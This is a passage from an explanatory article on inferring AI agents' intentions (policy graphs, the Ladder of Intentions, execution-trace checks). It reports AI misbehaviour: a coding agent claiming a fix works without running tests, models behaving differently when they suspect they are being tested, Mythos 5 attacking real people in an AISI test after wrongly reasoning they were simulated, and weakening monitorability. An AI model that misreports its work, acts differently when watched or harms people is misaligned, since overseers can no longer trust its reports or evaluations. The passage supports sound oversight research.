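confidence = 1 − entropy of the probabilities / highest possible entropy

If four intentions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, confidence is only 0.21, although one intention is clearly ahead. The agent's instructions encourage it to ask questions when confidence is low and to act on the most likely intention when it is high.

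Xia and colleagues tested this framework on 90 simulated social situations, such as negotiations, with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the speaker. The model's overall score rose from 3.13 to 3.45 with the framework, or about 10%, although the paper's text gives 9.0%. It scored 3.38 when told its partner's true intention instead. However, it did better at achieving its own goal with the true intention (7.62) than with the framework (7.32).

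These results don't show that Bayes' rule caused the improvement. The framework gave the small model advice from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and the study didn't test GPT-4o's advice without the probability calculations. GPT-4o also played the partner and scored the conversations. The researchers knew the partners' true intentions but didn't report how often the framework identified them correctly.

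### The Ladder of Intentions

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have also proposed the Ladder of Intentions, a scheme that covers rule-based agents, agents that learn by trial and reward, and agents built on language models. Its first level contains what the agent perceives. A statement about things on one level belongs at least one level higher. For example, "this edit will make the test pass" belongs on the second level because it refers to an action and what the agent will perceive afterwards. Higher levels include strategies and priorities, such as fixing the bug before tidying the code.

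The second level can take different forms. A planning program may have a rule that going up increases the agent's height by one. An agent trained by reward may instead have learned that going up from a certain place is worth 0.7. In Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to write the programs that control it, the second level includes feedback on how to correct a faulty program.

At each level, an observer can ask what the agent intended, which beliefs made its choice seem useful and why it held those beliefs. An observer can use a policy graph with intentions to find answers at the second level from the agent's observed behaviour, and Montese is trying to extend it to priorities. The scheme makes agents easier to compare, but it doesn't show which beliefs a language model used, especially if the model never wrote them down.

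### Can we trust explanations by purpose?

Montese doubts that explanations by purpose are reliable for agents with language-model components. She argues that these models learn to predict the next piece of text rather than to understand what language means, and that this weakens the causal link between a model's input and output. She leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible.

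The way a model was trained doesn't rule out explaining it with a policy graph. The Overcooked agents learned to raise a score, and the method didn't require them to understand what soup is. An intention value is only the estimated probability that the agent will bring about an outcome, and we can check it on new runs. We can also test whether a language model acts in order to bring about an outcome by securing that outcome in advance and seeing whether the model's actions change. Montese's doubt is more serious if small changes in wording change the model's actions, because a short description of the state will then leave out something important.

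*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) breaks the user's goal into requirements and tracks, for each one, what the agent appears committed to and what evidence the log contains. If a coding agent reports that its fix works but never ran a test, the log contains a commitment but no evidence for it. This method makes explanations easier to check, but it doesn't reveal whether the agent had another purpose that the user never mentioned.

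Developers could also make an agent's purposes explicit when they build it. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, argue for keeping separate beliefs, desires and intentions in agents that use learned models. An investigator could then read the stored intention instead of inferring it. That would help only if the stored intention controlled what the agent did, and an outside observer may not have access to it.

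### When an agent suspects a test

Even a well-made graph can mislead if it is based on recordings from tests and the agent behaves differently elsewhere. A language model may behave differently during a test if it suspects that it is being tested.

This is a sampling problem. If the agent's suspicion affects its actions and the predicates leave it out, the graph averages over both situations:

P(a|s) = P(suspects|s) × P(a|s, suspects) + P(doesn't suspect|s) × P(a|s, doesn't suspect)

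Suppose a coding agent checks its work 95% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of the recorded cases, the graph's estimate of how often it checks its work will be 88%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real jobs, the true rate there is about 64%. Recording more tests of the same kind would make the 88% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 64%.

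We don't know how large this effect is in practice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses tests in which the AI company Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The same was true in 36% of transcripts for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

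An observer could add a predicate for whether the agent has mentioned being tested, but what a model writes may not explain what it does. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who weren't part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

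A suspicion that the model never writes down would be harder still to include in a graph. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. The most direct check is to build one graph from tests and another from real use, with the same predicates, and compare the agent's actions in matching states. A difference would show that the test graph doesn't describe the agent in real use, though it wouldn't prove that suspicion was the cause, since real jobs may differ from tests in other ways.
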